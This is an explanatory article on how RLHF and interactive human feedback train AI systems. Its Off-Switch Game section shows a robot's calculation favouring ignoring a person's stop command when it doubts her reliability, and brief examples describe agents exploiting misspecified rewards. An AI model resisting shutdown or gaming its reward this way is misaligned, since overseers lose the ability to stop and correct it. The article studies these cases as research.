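# Interactive Human Feedback and Preference Labels as Training Signals for AI

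## What are preference labels, and what is interactive feedback?

Engineers train many AI systems on human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour in most everyday tasks. Some of these judgements are preference labels, which record which of two or more finished outputs a person preferred, but not why. Others come from interactive feedback, which is what people do and say while they work with the system, such as showing it the task, correcting it, answering its questions, praising it or stopping it. Preference labels are the classic training signal for chatbots, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Interactive feedback is older, and much of the research on it concerns robots.

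### One cup, one laptop

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk on a path that runs over an open laptop, and a person watching wants it to go around. Roboticists use versions of this scene as a test. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries a coffee cup near a laptop and a person, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a case where the robot should avoid the laptop only if the cup is open. The person watching could tell the robot what they want in at least six ways.

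A robot can show a person two videos, one of a path over a laptop and one of a path around it, and ask which she prefers. If she picks the path around the laptop, the preference label records only that choice. If that path was also slower, the label is as consistent with a preference for slow movement as with a preference for avoiding the laptop.

In a demonstration, she performs the task herself, here by guiding the arm along the whole path, and the learner uses the recording. This conveys far more than a choice between videos, though she may not have intended all of it. In Merker and colleagues' example, the user keeps the mug well clear of the laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person.

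She can push the arm sideways as it moves. That is a correction: she changes something the learner is doing or has just done. Conventional controllers handle a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then goes back to its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the force as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, and their robot changes the rest of its current movement accordingly. Pushes are noisy, however. A shove that moves the cup away from the laptop may also tilt it, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the shove will learn something she never meant. If she takes over control altogether while the arm is moving, the correction is an intervention. (Usage varies here. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep "correction" for changes made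 after the run and call all changes during it interventions.)

She can say "not over the laptop". This identifies the object that matters, which a video ranking doesn't do, but it doesn't specify whether a closed cup may pass over the laptop.

A wince is implicit feedback, a reaction that the person did not mean as training data. To learn from it, the learner first needs a way to translate facial expressions into judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one solution, in which researchers pay people in a way that makes them want a known outcome, record their reactions, and fit the translation to those recordings.

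She can also hit the emergency stop, which prevents the spill but doesn't show the robot a better path. Kaufmann and colleagues treat emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback because they are rare and carry little information about what the robot should do.

The ranking and the wince are evaluative feedback, like a "well done", because they concern how good the behaviour was. The demonstration and the push are directive because they show what the robot should have done instead. The spoken sentence is mostly directive, but it only rules out a region and leaves the choice of detour to the robot.

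### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose its next action or word. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, such as the cup's whole trip or a chatbot's whole answer. A reward is a number that rates how good the behaviour was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its trajectories get higher rewards. In robotics, the reward is often a weighted sum of measurable features. For the coffee scene, Merker and colleagues use the cup's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person and how upright it stays. Only the person knows the right weights, so the system has to infer them from what she does.

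Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the inference the form that most later work follows:

1. The current policy produces some behaviour, from which the system draws pairs of video clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person marks which clip in each pair is better.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that predict those choices.
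4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats.

Language models usually go through another stage before these. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked sets of four to nine outputs on prompts from a pool of 33,000, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. It also penalized the model for drifting from the imitation-trained version, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

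Step 3 needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the detour scores 2 and the path over the laptop scores 0, the formula predicts that people will pick the detour 88% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. Fitting penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. That penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the detour and 2.13 if she picks the other path, so surprising answers change the scores most.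 Raters also make mistakes on easy pairs, which the formula treats as almost impossible when the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which would lower the 88% here to 84%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that skips the separate reward model. It works because a reward can be recovered from the best policy for it, up to a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Substituting that expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the language model itself. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning.

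### Where the single number comes from

A comparison orders two outputs without scoring either. The word "scalar", meaning a single number, causes some confusion here because it describes the output of the reward model, which is fitted afterwards. A comparison carries at most one bit of information (slightly more if the form allows a tie), and less when the answer was predictable. Rankings are longer orderings. A ranking of nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's contractors saw at once, yields 36 pairs but at most about 18 bits, because most of the pairs follow from the others.

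Star ratings and thumbs-up buttons differ because the person directly scores a single output. In graded comparisons, the person marks how much better one answer is than another. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of the eight-point scale used for Anthropic's early Claude models. He adds that in practice almost everyone discards the grades and keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

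### Three differences that people run together

The contrast between preference labels and interactive feedback combines three distinctions. The first is how much information a single message contains. The second is whether the feedback is on-policy, meaning that it concerns behaviour which the learner's current policy produced. The third is whether the teacher and learner respond to each other. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that effective teaching needs communication in both directions, in which the learner gives the teacher something to react to and then reacts in turn.

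These vary separately, as a few of the systems already mentioned show.

| Feedback | Content of one message | On-policy? | Mutual response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by guiding the arm | A whole trajectory | No, the person produces the behaviour | No, the arm is passive |
| Comparisons during training (Christiano and colleagues) | One choice | Yes | A little: the system picks pairs on which its reward models disagree |
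| Targeted questions (Merker and colleagues) | One choice, about a named feature | No, the simulated pairs come from a prepared bank | Yes, each question depends on the earlier answers |
| Push on a moving arm (Losey and colleagues) | A direction and a force | Yes | Yes, the arm changes course and the person can push again |

The targeted questions are the oddest combination because each answer is an ordinary preference label, yet the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and chooses the next pair based on her answer.

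Written comments can be detailed without being interactive. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a summariser that learned from only 100 human-written comments. A comment can explain exactly what is wrong with a summary, but people can write a batch of them offline, without any exchange with the model. By contrast, a thumbs-up in a chat window is live and concerns the current model's latest response, but it gives only one bit of information.

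A study that replaces batches of comparisons with live corrections changes all three things at once, so a better result does not show which of them helped. Christiano and colleagues changed only the timing. They kept comparisons as the format, with simulated answers in place of human ones, but collected all the labels at the start of training. In that experiment, this change alone left the reward model capturing only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it rallied endlessly.

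### Why comparisons became standard

Interactive teaching came before learning from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues date agents that learn from rewards given directly by people to 2001, and agents that take advice about actions to 2005. TAMER, a well-known method for learning from a trainer's praise and criticism, followed in 2009. Two groups independently proposed reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011.

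In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a trainer could watch. They used a reward model in the trainer's place, so people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They chose comparisons over scores mainly because people gave them more consistently, and contractors needed only three to five seconds for each. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

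Comparisons suited language even better, because picking the better of two summaries is easier than writing a good one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The pattern held for general instructions, where labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

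Researchers also deliberately made the feedback less interactive when they moved to language. An earlier summarisation project had trained on labels as they came in, and ended up with summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large offline batches and supervised their labellers closely, which brought agreement between labellers and researchers to 77%. Each judgement takes little effort and requires no skill at the task itself, but their training set still took thousands of hours to label.

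Neither OpenAI team presented comparisons as the best signal. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that labellers could edit outputs or explain their choices, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way" to convey what people want. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback, called pairwise comparison a "very limited way to provide feedback".

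### What the pipeline had gained by 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) argues that the post-training recipe changed more in the past year than in the three before it. In 2022 and 2023 the recipe followed InstructGPT's sequence of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024 open recipes used direct preference optimisation as the middle step and had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. In 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning the main part of the recipe. Some developers now train many specialist models and merge them into a single model, which learns from all the specialists on text that the single model generates.

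*PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant method for reasoning and also covers two additions. Rubrics split answer quality into criteria written for the specific prompt, and a language model grades the answer on each one. On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the correct answer while the student sees only the problem, and training moves the student's choice of each word closer to the teacher's. The student therefore gets a signal at every word, whereas a standard reward model gives one score for the whole answer.

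Most of this extra detail comes from programs and other models. Richer feedback from people is much less common. Lambert lists written critiques and labels on individual words among the alternatives to pairwise choice, but notes that they are harder to collect and that developers seldom use them extensively.

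## How much does each kind of feedback tell a learner?

A ranking, a push and a spoken sentence come in different units, so it is hard to compare how much a robot can learn from each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common measure by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. Whatever the person did was probably better, by her own standards, than the other things she could have done. How much a learner can conclude depends on what those alternatives were and how reliably she picks among them.

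### The formula

The choice set $C$ contains the options the learner assumes she chose among. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because rewards apply to trajectories, not to sentences or button presses. If the person's reward function is $r$, the chance that she gives feedback $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c')))}$$

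If an option stands for several trajectories, $r(\psi(c))$ is their average reward. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form as follows. Suppose a learner knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The exponential distribution above is the one that adds no further assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

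The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Reward functions that predicted the feedback become more probable, and the others become less probable. The sum in the first formula can be hard to compute. It has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one for every trajectory the person could have shown. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that there may be infinitely many such trajectories, so working systems have to approximate the sum.

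### What she could have done instead

In the coffee scene, the five main kinds of feedback translate as follows.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The path in the clip |
| Demonstration | Every path she could guide the arm along | That path |
| Correction | Every push she could give | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | The path so far and then standing still, or the whole planned path |
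| Language | Every relevant instruction | An even mix of the paths that obey it |

Only the comparison shows the person her options. In the other cases engineers have to guess them.

When a person gives feedback in language, the instructions she could have given but didn't are also evidence of what she wants. For example, a robot that took "not over the laptop" literally could obey it by standing still forever. But if she had wanted that, "stay there" would have been a better instruction, because it allows only standing still, while "not over the laptop" also allows many other paths. The formula therefore lowers the probability that she wanted a motionless robot. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and here it follows from the choice set without any extra rule.

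The same method also applies to evidence that nobody meant to give. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, the people who live there have presumably been walking around it, so the robot should avoid it too.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's paths differ in only three ways: around the laptop or over it, low or high over the table, and slow or fast. The person has a preference about each. A path's reward goes up by one for each feature she likes and down by one for each she doesn't, so changing one feature changes the reward by two. The learner starts by treating the eight possible combinations of preferences as equally likely, so learning her preferences completely would take three bits. The table gives the expected number of bits from one piece of feedback, first for a fairly reliable person and then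 for a clumsy one.

| Feedback | Options | Bits at β = 1 | Bits at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, paths differ in one feature | 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Comparison, paths differ in all three | 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Correction that flips one feature or none | 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Demonstration | 8 | 1.42 | 0.19 |

We can check the top row with two paths that differ only in whether they go around the laptop. Their rewards differ by two, so at β = 1 she picks the one she prefers 88% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. Being 88% certain of the answer leaves 0.53 bits, so the learner has gained 0.47 bits.

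When the paths differ in all three features, there is a one-in-four chance that one of them matches her preferences on all three. In that case the gap between the paths is six points and she almost never makes a mistake; otherwise the gap is still two points. The average gain rises to 0.60 bits, though the learner can't tell from her answer which feature decided it.

A demonstration lets her set all three features at once. She gets each one right 88% of the time, so each feature provides 0.47 bits and the whole demonstration provides 1.42. After one demonstration, the learner assigns 68% probability to the exact combination of tastes she displayed, up from 12.5%. After a one-feature comparison, it assigns only 22% to each of the four combinations that fit her answer.

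Now suppose she compares clips well (β = 1) but is clumsy at guiding the arm (β = 0.3). Her demonstration gets each feature right only 65% of the time, and its value drops to 0.19 bits, less than half that of the simplest comparison. If she were equally unreliable at everything, the demonstration would still be slightly more informative, so the reversal in this example comes entirely from the difference in skill.

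The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the arm is too stiff for her to hold it low, so every path she can demonstrate is high. A learner that assumes all eight paths were open to her will be 88% confident that she likes high paths. A learner that accounts for the stiff arm will stay at 50% on that question and still learn about the other two. A larger choice set can provide more information, but only if the person can search it well and the learner models it correctly.

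An instruction such as "go around the laptop" gives 0.47 bits in this example if she picks from the six sentences that fix one feature. This figure understates how much language can convey, because the example makes every feature equally important, while in real tasks naming a feature also reveals that it matters. *LILO* (2025), which uses written feedback to guide a search for good designs, found that one statement could outperform 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons.

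The ranking of feedback types also changes with the amount of feedback. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assumed a person who never makes mistakes and measured how many reward functions remained possible in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most and demonstrations came third. Each demonstration shows that one path is better than many alternatives, but it only identifies the best path from a given start. Comparisons can rank any two paths, including two bad ones, so enough of them put every path in order.

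However, Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to distinguish some reward functions that differ in another. If no path in the kitchen goes near a laptop, for example, nothing the person does there will show how she feels about laptops.

### When the learner guesses the options wrongly

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) measures the damage done when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

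Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava to a goal worth two points. She always gives the best demonstration in her own choice set, but the robot interprets it using a different one. The researchers sorted the mismatches between the two sets into five classes and ran 24 cases of each, on four grids. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that used the correct choice set.

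The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot's wrong beliefs often led to the same route as correct ones. Mean regret was also small in most classes. It was 0.04 when the robot's set left out some of the person's options but kept the best one, and 0.23 when the set included all her options and a better one she didn't have. But it rose to 2.06 when each side had options the other lacked and the best option was only in the robot's set. In that class, her demonstration can be the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. A few large losses produced most of this average, and the worst was nearly 25 points.

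Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural bias. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to read "goal" as "end". The only route that avoided the lava didn't end at the goal, so she demonstrated a long route that touched lava. The robot lost 0.67 points because it assumed she had considered the safer route and rejected it.

They advise assuming too many options rather than too few, since a large set makes the disastrous class less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, a user steering a robot arm with a joystick can't avoid tilting a coffee cup. If the robot assumes she could have kept the cup upright, it will conclude that she likes spills. They prove that when the user chooses perfectly among the options she has, a robot that overestimates those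 options can, in the worst case, become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing.

Their robot therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones that the person could certainly have given, such as a noisier version or one with fewer joystick movements. Ten students taught an arm three tasks under conditions that stopped them from demonstrating what they wanted. Comparing demonstrations this way recovered the intended reward more accurately than a method that assumed the students could demonstrate anything.

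The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A generous choice set is fairly safe when the person can perform the best behaviour, but risky when she can't. Freedman and colleagues' averages fit this, since the 0.23 comes from people who lacked the best option. Jonnavittula and Losey's assumption seems better for someone who uses a joystick or has a physical disability. The two papers do disagree about confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, while the proof for a flawless chooser gives the reverse. Neither direction is safe to treat as a general rule.

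### How reliable is each kind of feedback?

Many systems set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether estimating β separately for each kind helps. They used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a hidden reward. In a calibration stage, they told the person (usually a simulated one) which colours to value, collected feedback, and fitted β to how well the feedback matched those values. The learner then used that β to infer a new reward from five more pieces of feedback.

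Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. In the worked example, a clumsy demonstrator with β = 0.3 displays her exact combination of tastes only 27% of the time, but a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns a 68% probability to the combination she displays, because it treats her slips as deliberate. A learner that assumes too low a β keeps more possibilities open than it needs to, but its best guess can still be right. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β when in doubt.

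A fitted β also helped when the demonstrator's errors were not random. In one test, the simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and overly attentive to extreme rewards. On a scale where 0 means behaving as well as if the reward were known and 1 means behaving randomly, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. But fitting did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about their luck, because no value of β reproduces that bias.

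Sometimes the learner got more information from comparisons than from demonstrations, even when β was the same for both. This doesn't happen in the three-feature example, which has no uninformative paths. But many tasks have lots of acceptable, uninformative paths, and a noisy demonstrator usually takes one of them. A well-chosen comparison leaves these out and forces a choice between two options that differ in a way the learner needs to know about.

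Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations on the grid for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, and the method depends on telling people which reward function to pursue during calibration, which is easy with coloured tiles but much harder with a chatbot.

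Ordinary RLHF can mostly ignore β, because when all the feedback consists of comparisons and the rewards can take any scale, doubling β and halving every reward gives the same predictions. β becomes important once a system combines feedback of several kinds or from several people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a separate β, but notes that one β per person cannot capture how that person's reliability varies by context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one comparison to the next, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less.

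### What a robot can infer from being switched off

A person pressing a robot's emergency stop is evidence that the robot's plan was bad. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when this evidence is valuable enough for a robot to leave its off switch working. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 3 points or −1 point to her. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, letting her choose is worth 1.5, because she blocks the plan exactly when it is bad. A robot that is uncertain about her wishes and aims only to satisfy them therefore does better by letting her keep the ability to switch it off.

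The result depends on her reliability. At β = 1, letting her decide is worth 1.29 points, still better than acting at once, and a press raises the probability that the plan was bad from 50% to 94%. At β = 0.3, her decision is worth only 0.85, so the robot would do better to ignore her, and a press raises the probability only to 67%. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the opposite way, so zero means a perfect decision-maker.) They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same calculation applies to adults whenever the robot underestimates their reliability. Underestimating β is the cautious error when a robot is learning from demonstrations, but here it makes the robot less likely to let people stop it.

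What a learner can infer from a press of the stop button depends on what else it assumes the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues assume the person either presses or doesn't. Ghosal and colleagues let her choose when to press, so each second she waits is also evidence about what the robot was doing then. *MAVRL* (2026) simulates a person who becomes more likely to press as the losses from bad behaviour add up. In the first two versions, the learner compares the robot's path only with a shortened copy of it, so it can learn that the next stretch was bad, but nothing about features that never appeared on that path. Jeon and colleagues add that a person who presses stop has also decided not to push the robot's arm or say anything, and a robot could learn from that choice too.

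### Where the formalism fits badly

The formula describes someone who picks the option with the highest reward, perhaps with some mistakes, whereas a teacher picks the most instructive option. If she exaggerates the detour around the laptop to make the lesson clear, a robot using the formula will infer that she prefers very wide detours.

Feedback that depends on the learner's progress causes a similar problem. People praise or criticise a robot relative to what they expected of it, so they may praise a wobbly delivery on Monday and criticise the same delivery on Friday. Jeon and colleagues handle this by comparing the robot's path with the one the person expected. But the robot doesn't observe the person's expectations, which change as it improves.

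The person giving feedback may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that the way they behave stays fixed, even though someone new to a task is still learning how to do it. To combine signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback, which assumes that each piece depends only on the reward. But a second push that corrects the effects of the first also depends on the first push.

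Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that noisy rationality is too simple in general, and that models of people need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. It is less clear how much accuracy a learner loses by keeping the assumption. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because they have not seen the larger one.

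Learning a person's biases along with her reward could correct for them, but this generally takes more information than her behaviour provides. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't generally reveal both. If someone keeps choosing the path over the laptop, she may like that path or be consistently bad at avoiding it. The extra information could come from calibration tasks with a known reward.

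*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives some reason to think that better models of people will usually yield better inferred rewards, even if no model is perfect. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof places the errors at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. If, roughly, raising the reward of an option never makes people less inclined to choose it, the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Experiments with simulated biases and with real players of a lunar-landing game fit this more hopeful result.

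All these calculations also assume that there is one reward function to find, that the person had it before anyone asked, and that a single number can rank any two outcomes. She may be making up her mind as she watches, or find that she can't rank a spill against a delay. The instruction "not over the laptop" may be a decision about today rather than a lasting preference. If several people share the kitchen, pooling their feedback produces a reward function that may match none of their individual preferences.

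Measuring feedback by what it reveals about the reward also ignores what it teaches about how to do the task. The formalism assumes that once the robot knows what the person wants, it can work out how to do it. A robot that already knows the person wants the coffee delivered without a spill would get zero bits from watching her deliver it, even if it doesn't know how to keep a full cup level around a corner.

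## What does a preference label leave out?

When the person watching the robot picks the path around the laptop, her label does not record which part of the movement decided her choice, why she chose it, how much she cared, who she is, what she couldn't see, or whether she found the two clips comparable. A large dataset can make up for some of these gaps if certain assumptions hold, but more labels won't fill the others.

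### Which part of the output decided the choice

Two chatbot answers to the same question may differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout. A preference label marks one whole answer as better, so the reward model has to learn from other comparisons which differences affect people's choices.

In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a chatbot arena, where people vote between competing language models. One arena had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 votes on average.

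Reward models get around this by scoring features of the text, which recur across answers. In the simplest version, the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. For the coffee robot, that could be

$$r_A - r_B = w_{\text{detour}}\,\Delta_{\text{detour}} + w_{\text{slow}}\,\Delta_{\text{slow}}$$

where each Δ is 1 if only path A has the feature, −1 if only path B has it and 0 otherwise. If the detours in the dataset are all slow and the direct paths are all fast, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, however many labels there are. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently smooth reward, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But a model can predict choices well on pairs like these and still credit the wrong feature.

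Pairs that differ in only one feature avoid the problem. A rater can also avoid it by marking the sentence that decided her choice, which sets the other differences in the formula to zero. Marking takes extra time, and it works only if she knows what swayed her.

### The reason for the choice

A person comparing two clips may judge what happened in them or how well the agent acted. The standard model assumes that people judge what happened. It adds up the reward within each clip to get the partial return, and predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip with the larger partial return.

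*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

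Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions. If V is the best total reward obtainable from a given position, and actions have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

The speeding car has high regret because V, the expected future reward under optimal behavior, drops sharply by the end of the clip. When luck is involved, the full version of regret counts only the decisions, so buying a lottery ticket is an equally bad decision whether the ticket wins or loses.

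To test this, the researchers taught people the rewards in a simple game about a delivery van, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. After filtering, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. But neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person made, and the partial-return model about 54%. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small ones regret did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

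If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return, it learns how far each action falls short of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when this quantity is mistaken for a reward.

Engineers could also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's choices closer to whichever preference model the learning algorithm assumes. In groups of about 40 people, showing each clip's partial return or regret on screen shifted choices towards the measure shown. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating those numbers requires already having the reward function.

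Training people to calculate the measures also worked, with ten people per group. When they moved on to a different game, the training on partial return carried over but the training on regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Labels from people trained on partial return matched the partial-return model well but led to poor driving, so agreement with a model's assumptions doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

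The easiest change was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the first rewording produced a statistically significant shift, and each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people think about expected results moved them towards judging decisions instead.

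So far, this problem mainly affects robots and game-playing agents. Most chatbot training treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between these preference models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of preference model to matter more as language models train on longer sequences of decisions.

### How strong the preference was

A system that has to take risks needs to know how much people prefer one outcome to another, not only which one they prefer. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can choose a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or in a loss of 10 points. If a win is worth 11 points, the robot should gamble, and if it is worth 9, it shouldn't. A person who never makes mistakes will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases. Because her labels are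 the same either way, the robot can't learn from them whether to gamble, no matter how many she gives.

A person who makes mistakes reveals more. With a rationality parameter of β = 0.1, she would wrongly choose the safe result over an 11-point win 25% of the time, and the loss over the safe result 27% of the time. The learner can infer from these error rates that the win matters slightly more to her than the loss. If the win were worth 9 points, she would wrongly choose the safe result over it 29% of the time, and the learner would infer that the loss matters slightly more.

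*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if labelers' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the data are unlimited, comparisons reveal the sizes of the reward gaps between trajectories as well as their order. This information is enough to choose the best policy in the same environment.

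Both conditions are hard to meet. At β = 1, the same person would make a mistake about once in 60,000 comparisons of the 11-point win with the safe result, and once in 22,000 comparisons of the safe result with the loss. Telling these rates apart directly would take a huge number of repeated comparisons, but most answers in a language dataset appear in only one. Mistakes also depend on how hard a difference is to see. Raters may split 60–40 between two long proofs because the error in one is hard to find, even though it invalidates the proof.

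Knox and colleagues found that when all the clips have the same length, preference labels also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Adding two points per step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choices don't change. But a van that was losing one point per step would now gain one, so it could earn more by never arriving than by hurrying to its destination. Skalse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that people compare fragments of every length, including a single step with no step at all, though people are rarely given such comparisons in real questionnaires.

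Sun and colleagues argue that much of this doesn't matter for language models, because a reward model that ranks answers correctly is enough to pick the best one. This argument is good when a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. It is weaker for standard RLHF, which balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the size of the differences between scores affects the result.

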